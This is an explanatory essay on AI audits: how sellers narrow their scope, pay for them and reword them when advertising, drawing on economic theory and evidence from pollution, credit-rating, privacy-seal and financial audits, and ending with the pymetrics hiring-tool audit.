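# How AI audits are used to sell AI products, and what that does to the audits

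## What an AI audit is and how its result reaches a buyer

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. Companies that sell AI systems commission audits, along with narrower tests and certificates, and show the results to customers, regulators and the public, because buyers can rarely inspect how a product works. A hospital that licenses a tool for ranking job applicants does not see the data behind the ranking, and might not be able to interpret the data if it did, so it relies on what an outside examiner found. But several people, most of them working for the seller, may rewrite the examiner's finding before the hospital buys the tool.

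AI auditing borrows methods from financial auditing and from the social scientist's "audit study". Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited accounts to investors, who needed some check on managers they could not watch. Since the 1950s, social scientists have used the term "audit study" for a kind of field experiment, often one that looks for discrimination. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. Researchers who run audit studies often hope to expose something, whereas a professional firm working for a client aims "to produce comfort", a phrase Mökander takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power.

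### Tests, audits, attestations and certificates

Sellers use terms such as "audit" and "certification" loosely. The standard definitions are in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A test determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, such as feeding 20,000 CVs to a hiring tool and recording which ones it selects. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and judges how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. An attestation is a formal statement that the object has met them. It is called a declaration if the product's maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does. A certificate is the document that records a certification. An attestation holds only for a defined scope and is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

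*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable general-purpose models. It distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises a system, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim about the system is true. An audit may include both.

The labels for who does the audit cause more confusion. ISO/IEC defines a first-party audit as one done by the provider, or by an outsider acting for the provider and under its control. A second-party audit is done from the user's side, for instance by a purchaser checking a supplier. A third-party auditor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in what is audited. People who write about AI accountability often use these terms differently. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) counts any auditor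 under contract to the developer as second-party, and reserves "third-party" for researchers, journalists, regulators and others with no contract. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) calls the hired firm an "external" auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) follows the convention of calling such a firm third-party, but adds that some people would deny it provides external oversight, because the developer pays it.

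| Who carries out the audit | ISO/IEC | Raji and colleagues | Hartmann and colleagues | Farley and Lansang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | first-party | first-party | first-party | internal |
| The buyer, or a firm the buyer hires | second-party | second-party | no separate label | no separate label |
| An independent firm the developer hires | third-party | usually third-party | second-party | external |
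| Researchers with no contract | third-party, unless they represent users | third-party oversight, by convention not an audit | third-party | third-party |

Sources also disagree about how to classify individual audits. Raji and colleagues give a 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook in Myanmar, by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, as an example of a third-party audit. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Tréhu, German Marshall Fund, 2022) classifies what seems to be the same assessment as a self-audit. A buyer who reads "third-party audited" on a slide should probably assume only that a body outside the company did the work, possibly one the company chose and paid.

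### The parts of an audit

The developer, a customer or a regulator may commission an audit. That party and the auditor agree on the criteria, which are the requirements the auditor will check against, and the scope, which sets the product and version, data, risks and period to be covered. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) say the criteria can include statutes, published standards and the audited organisation's own policies, so a company can pass an audit by meeting requirements it wrote itself.

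The auditor then reviews documents, collects and checks evidence, and reaches a conclusion. Accountants give their conclusions a level of assurance. For limited assurance, they report that they noticed nothing wrong. For reasonable assurance, they do more work and give a positive opinion. A careful report also names its intended readers and states its limits, including what the auditor did not see and what must stay unchanged for the conclusion to hold. These limits matter a good deal for AI because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks".

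Four kinds of document carry such conclusions to buyers, and they cover different ground.

A bias audit summary reports how often a tool selects people from different groups, usually as impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires yearly published bias audits of certain automated hiring tools.

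In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm reports on a company's controls over security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. It does not test whether a model treats people fairly. Pierce (2026), a SOC 2 auditor, writes in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that most companies selling software as an online service get asked for a SOC 2 report during the sales process. However, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes it as a restricted report for the company and its existing customers.

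An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation's management system for AI (its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling risk) meets an international standard within a stated scope. Mökander calls this kind of audit process-oriented, as opposed to technology-oriented auditing, which examines a system's outputs. A company with a well-run management system can still sell an inaccurate product.

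A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best available capability. An outside evaluator's report on such a model describes what testers found when they probed it for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Developers often cite these findings in the system cards they publish about their models. Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator who needs non-public access usually works under a custom contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

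### One hiring tool, from contract to purchase

Suppose a company sells Sorter, a fictional tool that scores CVs and recommends the best candidates for interview. Its sales staff keep losing deals to a rival that has an audit, so the company hires an audit firm. No law requires this audit or specifies what the company must publish from it.

The contract gives the company ownership of the report and a veto over its publication, in a clause that no customer will read. The two sides then agree that the audit will test version 3 of Sorter for bias by sex and race, using English-language CVs for customer-service jobs. It will not cover bias by age or disability, or the nursing and warehouse jobs for which the company also sells the tool. Nor will it address the more basic question of whether a high score predicts good work.

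For the test, three customers hand over the records of 24,000 applicants. The auditor sets aside 4,000 who did not give their sex or race, so the results don't show how Sorter treated them. The other 20,000 split evenly into four groups. Sorter selected 42% of the white men, 38% of the white women, 36% of the Black men and 30% of the Black women. Overall, it selected 39% of men and 34% of women, an impact ratio of 0.87, and 40% of white applicants and 33% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. Both ratios are above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact. But the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.71.

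The full report runs to 40 pages and contains all these figures, a list of what the auditor did not examine, and a recommendation to find out why Black women fare worse before the company sells the tool more widely. Few people outside the company read it. (Real reports can be hard to get too. In 2022 Goodman and Tréhu noted that anyone who wanted the audit of HireVue, a company that sells AI hiring software, had to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.) The one-page public summary gives the ratios for sex and for race. Both are correct, but the summary leaves out the 0.71, the recommendation and the 4,000 missing applicants.

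The marketing team turns the summary into a press release with the headline "Independent audit finds no bias in Sorter". The headline leaves out the criterion and the auditor's actual finding, which was two ratios above a threshold and one below it. The sales slide has only the auditor's logo beside the words "independently audited". It gives no date or version number, so nobody notices that the company now ships version 4. Then a hospital wants help with hiring nurses. Its purchasing officer has a form with the line "Independent bias audit?", looks at the slide and ticks yes. Nobody has written down a false number, but the hospital has bought a version that the auditor never tested, for a job outside the audit's scope.

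### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the common name for using an audit to give more assurance than its scope, method or independence supports. Goodman and Tréhu apply the term to inadequate audits, and audits without clear standards, that give "false assurance of compliance with norms and laws" and so provide cover for problematic or illegal practices. The term is modeled on greenwashing, where a company "can claim credit without doing the work".

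Goodman and Tréhu describe several conditions that produce false assurance. A company may audit itself without clear standards, which is their complaint about the Myanmar assessment. An assessor may also measure a company against the company's own goals. The US Federal Trade Commission often requires an outside assessment of this kind when it settles privacy cases. Goodman and Tréhu cite the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle's work on one that Google submitted. It suggested perfect compliance over a period when courts ruled against Google several times, including some rulings that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

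The auditor may also lack independence from the client. HireVue marketed its product as having passed a civil rights audit, and critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work. Vague scope is a problem because "audited" can refer to the code, the outputs or the people who act on the outputs, at any stage from design to use, and a system that passes in the laboratory may still perform badly in the field.

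Goodman and Tréhu's remaining condition is an absence of consequences, which can apply even to a good audit. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, formerly of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their final report, published in July 2020, was scathing. But nothing bound the company to act on it, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said Facebook would not make every change the auditors called for. Rashad Robinson of the campaign group Color of Change called the result "a road map without a vehicle". It seems a stretch to call this audit-washing, given how much embarrassing material the auditors made public. Goodman and Tréhu credit the auditors with the necessary independence and say only that the risk remains.

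Most of these conditions concern the audit itself. Sorter's auditor would meet them fairly well, having kept to a clear scope and reported an unfavorable number. The distortion came after the audit, and Farley and Lansang come closer to describing it when they name cherry-picking and selective publication as ways that audit-washing happens.

The audit of Sorter is sound, but the seller misdescribed it, and anyone who has the full report can discover this by comparing the report with the slide. Raji and colleagues give a real example of how companies can use audit results for their own ends. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a method it attributed to the ACLU. The claim did not address the ethical and legal challenges over how Clearview had obtained its face data, which were the subject of legal actions in California,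 Illinois and the European Union.

A weak audit is harder to catch when the vendor describes it accurately, because the advertisement matches the report. The fault is in the audit's criteria or method, and finding it takes someone who knows what a better audit would have measured. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, cites research on audits that may comply with Local Law 144 but still assess bias incompletely. A vendor can truthfully advertise such an audit as compliant. The study itself argues that a standard's design can contribute to audit-washing by lending credibility to audits that comply with its wording but miss its purpose.

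A fabricated audit is fraud. The auditor never ran the test, made up the records, or does not exist. Reading the report closely won't reveal a competent forgery, even to an expert in measuring bias, so someone has to contact the supposed auditor or check the underlying data. Goodman and Tréhu's account hardly covers fabrication, because it is about real audits done badly.

### Why companies pay for audits at all

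Being able to advertise an audit is a large part of what makes it worth buying, at least where no law requires one, so keeping audits out of advertising would remove much of the reason to commission them. Companies also have reasons to avoid being examined. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, founder of the audit firm ORCAA, as saying that the most common reason for not getting an auditing job is that lawyers fear losing "plausible deniability" if the auditor finds a problem the company cannot fix.

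The prospect of sales can outweigh that fear. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that a successful audit raises investors' confidence and other stakeholders' trust. Brundage and colleagues argue that audit credentials can set a provider apart in procurement, particularly with governments and regulated industries. Without such credentials, they say, careful developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". They argue that once buyers can see the difference, competition starts to reward careful developers and more companies submit to audits.

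The argument is good, but it depends on buyers being able to tell a rigorous audit from a thin one. If the hospital's purchasing officer treats both the same, Sorter's maker can make the same sale with the cheaper, thin audit and has no commercial reason to pay for the test that found the 0.71.

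## Who pays the auditor, and how payment affects the result

The hospital that bought Sorter could not tell a rigorous audit from a superficial one. Economists' standard account of markets where buyers cannot judge quality explains why sellers pay for certificates.

### Certificates in a market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer knows only the average quality of cars on sale, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who therefore keep their cars, and the average quality of cars on sale falls.

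Akerlof gives an example in which the whole market disappears. In it, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. At a price of 1, however, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

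A company with a good AI hiring tool is in much the same position as the owner of a good car. Akerlof lists some institutions that help: guarantees move the risk to the seller, brand names let disappointed buyers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licences and diplomas attest to skill. An AI audit is closest to a diploma. Writing about schools, Akerlof adds that the certifier has to be credible, since an able student gains little from a diploma that employers distrust.

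A certificate signals quality only if good products obtain it more often than poor ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. If good and poor products obtain the certificate equally often, seeing it should not change a buyer's beliefs about a product's quality.

A certifier may prefer to tell buyers little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri 1999) models a certifier that investigates sellers and then chooses what to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality clears some minimal standard, and it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, this is because buyers think the worst of any seller without a certificate, so sellers will pay a lot even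 for a pass that tells buyers very little. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers inform the public, notes that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep the exact test results confidential. It also gives the example of the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, whereas the EnergyGuide label, which is compulsory for large appliances in the US, gives the actual usage and expected cost.

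Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Many firms offer AI audits, but the finding may not apply to them because Lizzeri's certifiers decide for themselves what to reveal. Sorter's auditor had signed that decision over to its client, and competition for clients who want that control could just as well reduce disclosure.

### Three audits and one certificate

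Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company selects its auditor and pays the fee. Financial audits work this way, and so does the assurance companies buy for their sustainability reports. This allows opinion shopping, in which a company seeks out the auditor who gives the most favorable result or publishes only the most favorable audit. Opinion shopping can make a certificate much less informative even if every auditor is honest.

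Suppose half of the hiring tools on the market are good, and an honest audit passes 90% of good tools and 30% of poor ones. Out of 1,000 tools, 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 poor ones would pass, so a buyer who sees a pass can be 75% confident that the tool is good (450 out of 600).

If each seller can commission up to three audits and publish only a pass, a good tool fails all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so nearly all 500 good tools get a certificate. A poor tool fails all three with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, so about 329 of the 500 poor tools get one too. The buyer's confidence that a certified tool is good should drop to about 60%.

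| Audits the seller may commission | Good tools with a pass to show | Poor tools with a pass to show | Chance that a tool with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 2 | 99% | 51% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 65.7% | 60% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 97% | 51% |

With ten audits, the certificate is nearly worthless, because a buyer who knew nothing would already put the chance at 50%. But a buyer who sees one certificate will probably assume there was only one audit and still put the chance at 75%.

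The three audits would be very informative if the seller had to publish all of them. Three passes out of three would make the tool 96% likely to be good, two passes 56%, and one pass only 6%. The harm therefore comes from hiding the failures, and a buyer who can ask only one question about an audit might do well to ask how many others the seller commissioned.

The example assumes that the audits err independently. If three firms test the same records by the same method, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so a seller gains less by commissioning another audit. A seller who shops around also pays for more audits if the tool is poor, about 2.2 on average compared with 1.1 for a good one, but I don't expect fees of that size to deter a company chasing large contracts.

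A seller can get the same result more cheaply by choosing a lenient auditor at the start. Suppose a firm passes 90% of good tools and 60% of poor ones. A pass from that firm also leaves the buyer 60% confident that the tool is good, and there are no failed audits to discover.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

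The old system had many safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 for a typical textile plant. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then roughly $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required measurements.

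The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one that differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits that typically came about ten days after the audit. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
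- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks on a sample of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors seem to have written down a reading just under the limit by default, presumably because it was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

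The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This wasn't because better auditors had signed up for it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution in the plants they audited under the new rules. Those plants then cut their pollution, by 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. The state government adopted the reforms in January 2015.

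The researchers introduced the changes as a package and say they cannot separate the effects using the experiment. They also give reasons to think that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could undermine the higher pay with a side payment. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that the bonus for accuracy had its own effect in the second year. People nonetheless often cite the experiment as proof that auditors tell the truth once someone other than the client pays them. Raji and colleagues, for instance, credit the gain in accuracy to the common pool.

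The new system did not end false reporting either. At the plants that used it, auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band under the limit, while backchecks found 14% there.

### Bond ratings, factory audits and privacy seals

No one has run a comparable experiment on credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by the risk of default, but a change in who paid them in the 1970s comes close. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, then began charging the companies that issue the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses its rival Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark, because Moody's had made the same switch in 1970. It found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict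 of interest was greater, meaning those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

The historical evidence makes it fairly clear that payment by issuers raised ratings, but much less clear that it made them less useful. According to *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), agencies that charged issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies that charged investors, and the optimistic ratings that Jiang and colleagues found are consistent with ratings being more informative.

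Charging the reader of an audit can also bias the result. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives preliminary evidence that investors' own positions are likely to bias the ratings they pay for. Stahl and Strausz (2017) reach a similar conclusion in theory. Buyers want an inspection most when they are unsure about quality, so a certifier that charges buyers makes more money by keeping quality unclear, while one that charges sellers has no such incentive. For AI tools, this suggests that charging the hospital would not by itself produce an honest audit.

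Factory audits offer a larger sample. Brands check working conditions in their supply chains by commissioning these audits or requiring suppliers to commission them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when they had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. The study used existing records, so part of the difference associated with payment could be because factories that pay for their own audits actually have fewer violations. Still, the result is consistent with the one from Gujarat, and the findings about training and repeat visits suggest that changing who pays would not remove every source of leniency.

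TRUSTe's privacy seal is perhaps the closest precedent for an auditor's logo on an AI vendor's sales slide. TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to show the seal to visitors. Edelman compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the most visited, using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that automatically tested sites for spam, spyware and scams. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for popularity and looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

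Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe mostly relied on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. BBBOnLine's rival seal, which involved more thorough checks, did not have this problem. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though with numbers that small the advantage over sites without the seal was not statistically significant.

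The comparison is open to fair objections. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed, and SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, under which a site could send its users excessive email and still qualify for the seal. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was on its customer list by mistake and had never been certified. But it also wrote that, as an accreditation program, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", whereas a visitor who took the seal as a sign of safety would have wanted it to err on the side of caution.

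In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that, between 2006 and January 2013, TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported. TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The following March, the FTC (2015) finalized an order barring TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies sites. The FTC did not challenge the payment model or accuse TRUSTe of giving seals to sites that failed its standards.

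### Cross-selling, Enron and Sarbanes-Oxley

An auditor that also sells consulting to a client may hope to earn more from the consulting than from the audit, and a harsh report puts both incomes at risk. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for both services, and Enron's accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Raji and colleagues report a widely held view that these fees, together with Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client, contributed to the reckless accounting.

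The reviewed research mostly supports the worry about cross-selling. Financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Private garages that tested car emissions were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limit when they had more opportunity to sell the owners something else. Pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they had other business with the client. One study, however, found that the prospect of cross-selling could lower the quality of statutory audits but did not affect the independent expert reports that auditors wrote for takeover targets.

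The US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and it requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, testified in favor of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it.

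The audited company still selects and pays its auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

Inspection seems to be the part of the Act with the best evidence behind it. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically audited foreign companies. This is consistent with the results in Gujarat, where the reforms included backchecks.

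The evidence on rotating auditors is weaker. One study found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new partners caught some errors. An auditor who stays longer grows friendlier with the client but also learns how the business works. Raji and colleagues expect the same trade-off in AI audits, since an auditor might need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform.

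### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face similar incentives with fewer constraints. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from organic food to medical devices, and in every third-party system where the audited company chose and paid the auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. AI auditing had no established equivalent when *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) described the field. According to the paper, an auditor could try to win more clients by offering a very lenient audit, and little or nothing prevented this. Auditors who adopted stricter independence rules than the law required risked losing clients to less demanding competitors.

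Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, a company that carries out bias audits under New York's law. Their inside experience of the market makes the warning more credible, but a firm that sees itself as careful would also gain from rules that hold back cheaper rivals. The incentive is well established by analogy, but Lam and colleagues don't count how often clients shop around, and I know of no study that has measured it for AI audits.

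The size of the Gujarat effect does not carry over to AI audits. False reporting was so common in Gujarat that there was a lot to correct, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Pollution also has legal limits and standard units, so a second team can visit the same chimney ten days later and expect a comparable reading. Some AI audits could be repeated in a similar way. A second firm could run Sorter's 20,000 CVs through version 3 and recompute the impact ratios, if the company had kept both the records and the old version. A judgment about whether a company manages its risks well is much harder to repeat.

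Lam and colleagues' own method would leave more of the measuring to the client, who runs the bias tests and submits the evidence. The auditor then checks it, perhaps by watching staff redo a calculation. They argue that this separation keeps auditors from having to judge the rigor of their own tests, but concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. I would give that concession more weight, because the backchecks in Gujarat caught false readings by having someone else repeat the measurement.

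Cross-selling probably carries over to AI auditing, since some firms sell both audits and advice. Lam and colleagues describe themselves as consultants as well as auditors, though they do not say that they did both jobs for the same client. The fee may also reveal a problem with an audit. In Gujarat, audits were priced below the cost of the tests, which was a sign of trouble before anyone had taken a backcheck. A buyer of AI tools could ask what an audit cost and compare that with the cost of running the claimed tests.

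Raji and colleagues recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also recommend that an oversight board set rules on auditor rotation, discipline and the sale of other services. For frontier audits, payment schemes also raise problems of access and secrecy.

### Whether reputation and liability keep auditors honest

Defenders of the auditee-pays model reply that an auditor's business depends on its reputation. If buyers stop believing its reports, clients will stop paying for them, so no single fee is worth a dishonest report. Auditors can also face lawsuits and fines.

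This reasoning depends on whom the auditor needs to impress. Buyers value a reputation for rigor, but clients hire the auditor, and a client with something to hide values a reputation for leniency. In Gujarat, the reputation for leniency was the profitable one. The regulator thought so little of the audits that it barely reviewed them, but plants kept buying them because the law still required plants to file a report.

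Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's worthless certificate survived, even though users were free to ignore it, because some users learn slowly. If the first sites to hold a seal are trustworthy, users come to trust it, and worse sites can then profit from that trust for years. The membership lists fit this explanation. SiteAdvisor later rated none of the 28 sites with a seal in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 with one in January 2006. BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did not win the market. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones.

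Auditors also lose their reputation only after the bad audit is done. Andersen did not survive the Enron scandal, and other firms presumably took note, but the risk of ruin had not stopped it from approving the accounts. Auditors seem to behave better when well-informed people read their work. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post on investor-paid ratings found less bias where the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Bond investors also eventually find out whether a borrower defaults, and they can compare the outcome with the rating. A hospital that buys Sorter may never learn that the tool passed over good nurses, because the hospital does not see how rejected applicants would have done.

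Liability has not worked much better. Auditors in Gujarat risked being struck off, yet nearly a third of their readings were false. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications; Edelman proposes that certifiers should instead be liable for negligence when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. The FTC penalised TRUSTe $200,000, which campaign groups called "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that the sum was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it never carried out. A penalty of that size does little more than take back the fees, so a certifier that expects to escape detection some of the time still profits from skipping the work.

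## How the scope of an audit is negotiated

An auditor examines only what the contract covers, so even an honest, competent and well-paid auditor can tell a buyer very little. The company and the auditor agree on those terms before testing starts, and the company usually knows better than the auditor where the product is weak.

The table lists the main terms. The middle column gives a narrow choice that the maker of Sorter, the fictional CV-scoring tool, could ask for.

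| Term | A narrow choice | Why an accurate result would tell the hospital little |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The standard version 3 | The hospital gets version 4, adjusted for nursing jobs |
| Use case | Customer-service jobs | Sorter looks for different things in a nurse's CV |
| Risks | Bias only | A tool that picked applicants at random would pass |
| Groups covered | Sex and race, each on its own | The ratio of 0.71 for Black women never appears |
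| Data, and who supplies it | Records from three customers the company picks | The company may already know that these three have good results |
| Access | Documents and interviews, but not the tool | The auditor learns how the company describes Sorter, not how Sorter works |
| Criteria | The company's own policy, which accepts any ratio above 0.7 | Sorter passes even if the auditor finds the 0.71 |
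| Time and budget | Two weeks | "Found no problems" may mean that the auditor had no time to look |
| Right of review | The company sees the draft first and can ask for changes | Readers cannot tell a clean product from a softened draft |
| Right to publish | The company decides | The hospital sees only the audits that went well |

Where no law or standard sets the terms of an audit, very different reviews can be called audits. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that an auditor may examine one model or a random sample of many, may run its own tests or accept the company's statistics, and may publish everything or nothing.

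In the early audit market, nondisclosure agreements almost always covered audit reports, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the audit firm Parity, had turned down jobs because the client demanded to review the audit before it was made public.

### The pymetrics audit

The negotiation over the audit of pymetrics, a startup, is unusually well documented because the auditors published the contract. Pymetrics sold a screening tool in which job applicants played twelve short computer games. For each client, it trained a model on the gameplay of 50 to 100 of the client's best employees, and the model recommended the applicants who played most like them. The company told clients that it removed bias from every model before release.

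In March 2020 pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for a team of computer scientists to check that claim. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the terms and the results. The agreed subject was whether the company's process produced models that met the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics interpreted it. The auditors split this into five questions:

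- Does the source code calculate impact ratios correctly, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups?
- Do the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying corrupt data?
- Do safeguards stop the company's own staff from releasing an unfair model, by mistake or on purpose?
- Do the assumptions that pymetrics makes when it cleans the data distort the check?

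Pymetrics paid for the audit. Wilson and colleagues had considered working for free, but thought this would set a precedent that only people with other income could follow, and would exploit the graduate students on the team. They took the money as a grant to the university, which received all of it before they delivered their findings, so the company could not make payment depend on a good result.

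The auditors also kept their tests secret from pymetrics and kept the final say over what they wrote, including the right to publish unfavorable results. In return, pymetrics could review drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it in public, a practice borrowed from computer security. On a web page titled *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson posted the contract, the budget and a signed promise not to work for any of the company's competitors.

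The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors also fed in manipulated training data, but they could not get a biased model through without it being flagged.

On staff safeguards, the auditors found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias check and uploading the model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable. They also found that some groups had more missing data than others, and that pymetrics filled the gaps with the median for all players. Other ways of filling them barely changed the ratios.

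The audit's list of exclusions is longer than its list of questions. The auditors had agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups, and not to examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. On these terms, the audit would never have found Sorter's 0.71. The auditors did not ask whether the games predict good work, and they did not audit models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients or the yearly checks it said it ran on models already in use. They saw the code from seven completed client projects, five of which pymetrics had drawn at random, but the data from only one. They assumed that the material pymetrics gave them matched what it used, although they watched an employee build and release a model.

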